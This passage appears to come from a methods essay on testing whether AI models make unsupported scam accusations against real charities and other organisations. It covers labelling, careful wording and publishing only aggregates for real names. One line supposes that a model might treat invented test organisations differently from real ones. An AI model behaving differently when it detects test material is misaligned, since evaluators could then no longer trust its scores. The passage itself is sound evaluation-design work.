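Many organisations in a realistic test would have no official finding against them and no solid evidence of honesty. Good review scores can't supply that evidence. *LOKI* (2025) describes a system for finding scam websites. Of the sites it identified, 5,540 had ratings on Trustpilot, a review site, and 12% of those were rated "Excellent". Earlier researchers had used that rating to select legitimate websites, though some of the 12% may have been honest sites that the system flagged by mistake.

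It is better to give such organisations a third label, "unresolved", much as Topcuoglu and colleagues did with uncertain messages. When asked about an unresolved organisation, the assistant should report the evidence without giving a verdict. Calling it a scam would be an unsupported accusation even if a court later convicted its founders. The test should report these unsupported accusations separately, because nobody can say which of them were false.

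Testers will find it hard to justify the label "honest" for the most obscure charities, because there is so little about them online. They may have to visit the charity, speak to people it has helped and look at its bank statements. The assistant wouldn't see this evidence, so testers couldn't expect it to call the charity honest, but it would clearly be wrong to call the charity a scam.

Labels can also be worded so that they don't allege fraud. Daniel Acuña, who led the work on the journal-screening tool, told Beadle of Technology Networks, a science news site, that "predatory" was "a very loaded word". His team preferred "questionable" and based its definition on the criteria of a respected directory of journals. The tool flagged about 1,400 journals, and experts confirmed problems at more than 1,000 of them. Publishing the tool's raw results could therefore have unfairly accused up to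 400 journals.

### Publishing the results

A full log of the answers would contain false claims that real charities are scams. Once the log was online, another assistant could find those claims in a search and treat them as evidence.

Testers can publish the invented organisations in full, but only totals for the real ones. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of online merchants, similarly provides its records without the merchants' identities, along with hashes of the full assessments. Someone who later obtains the original file can use its hash to confirm that nobody has changed it. However, hashing a charity's name wouldn't hide it, because anyone could hash every name on the charity register and look for a match.

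Keeping the real names private makes the results harder for outsiders to check, so independent reviewers should have access to the names. Artificial Analysis found that models' scores on its public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. Testers would need to confirm that scores on invented and real organisations match as closely, because a model might treat invented ones differently.

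If an assistant repeatedly accuses a real charity that the testers have found to be honest, the testers should tell the developer and the charity privately.
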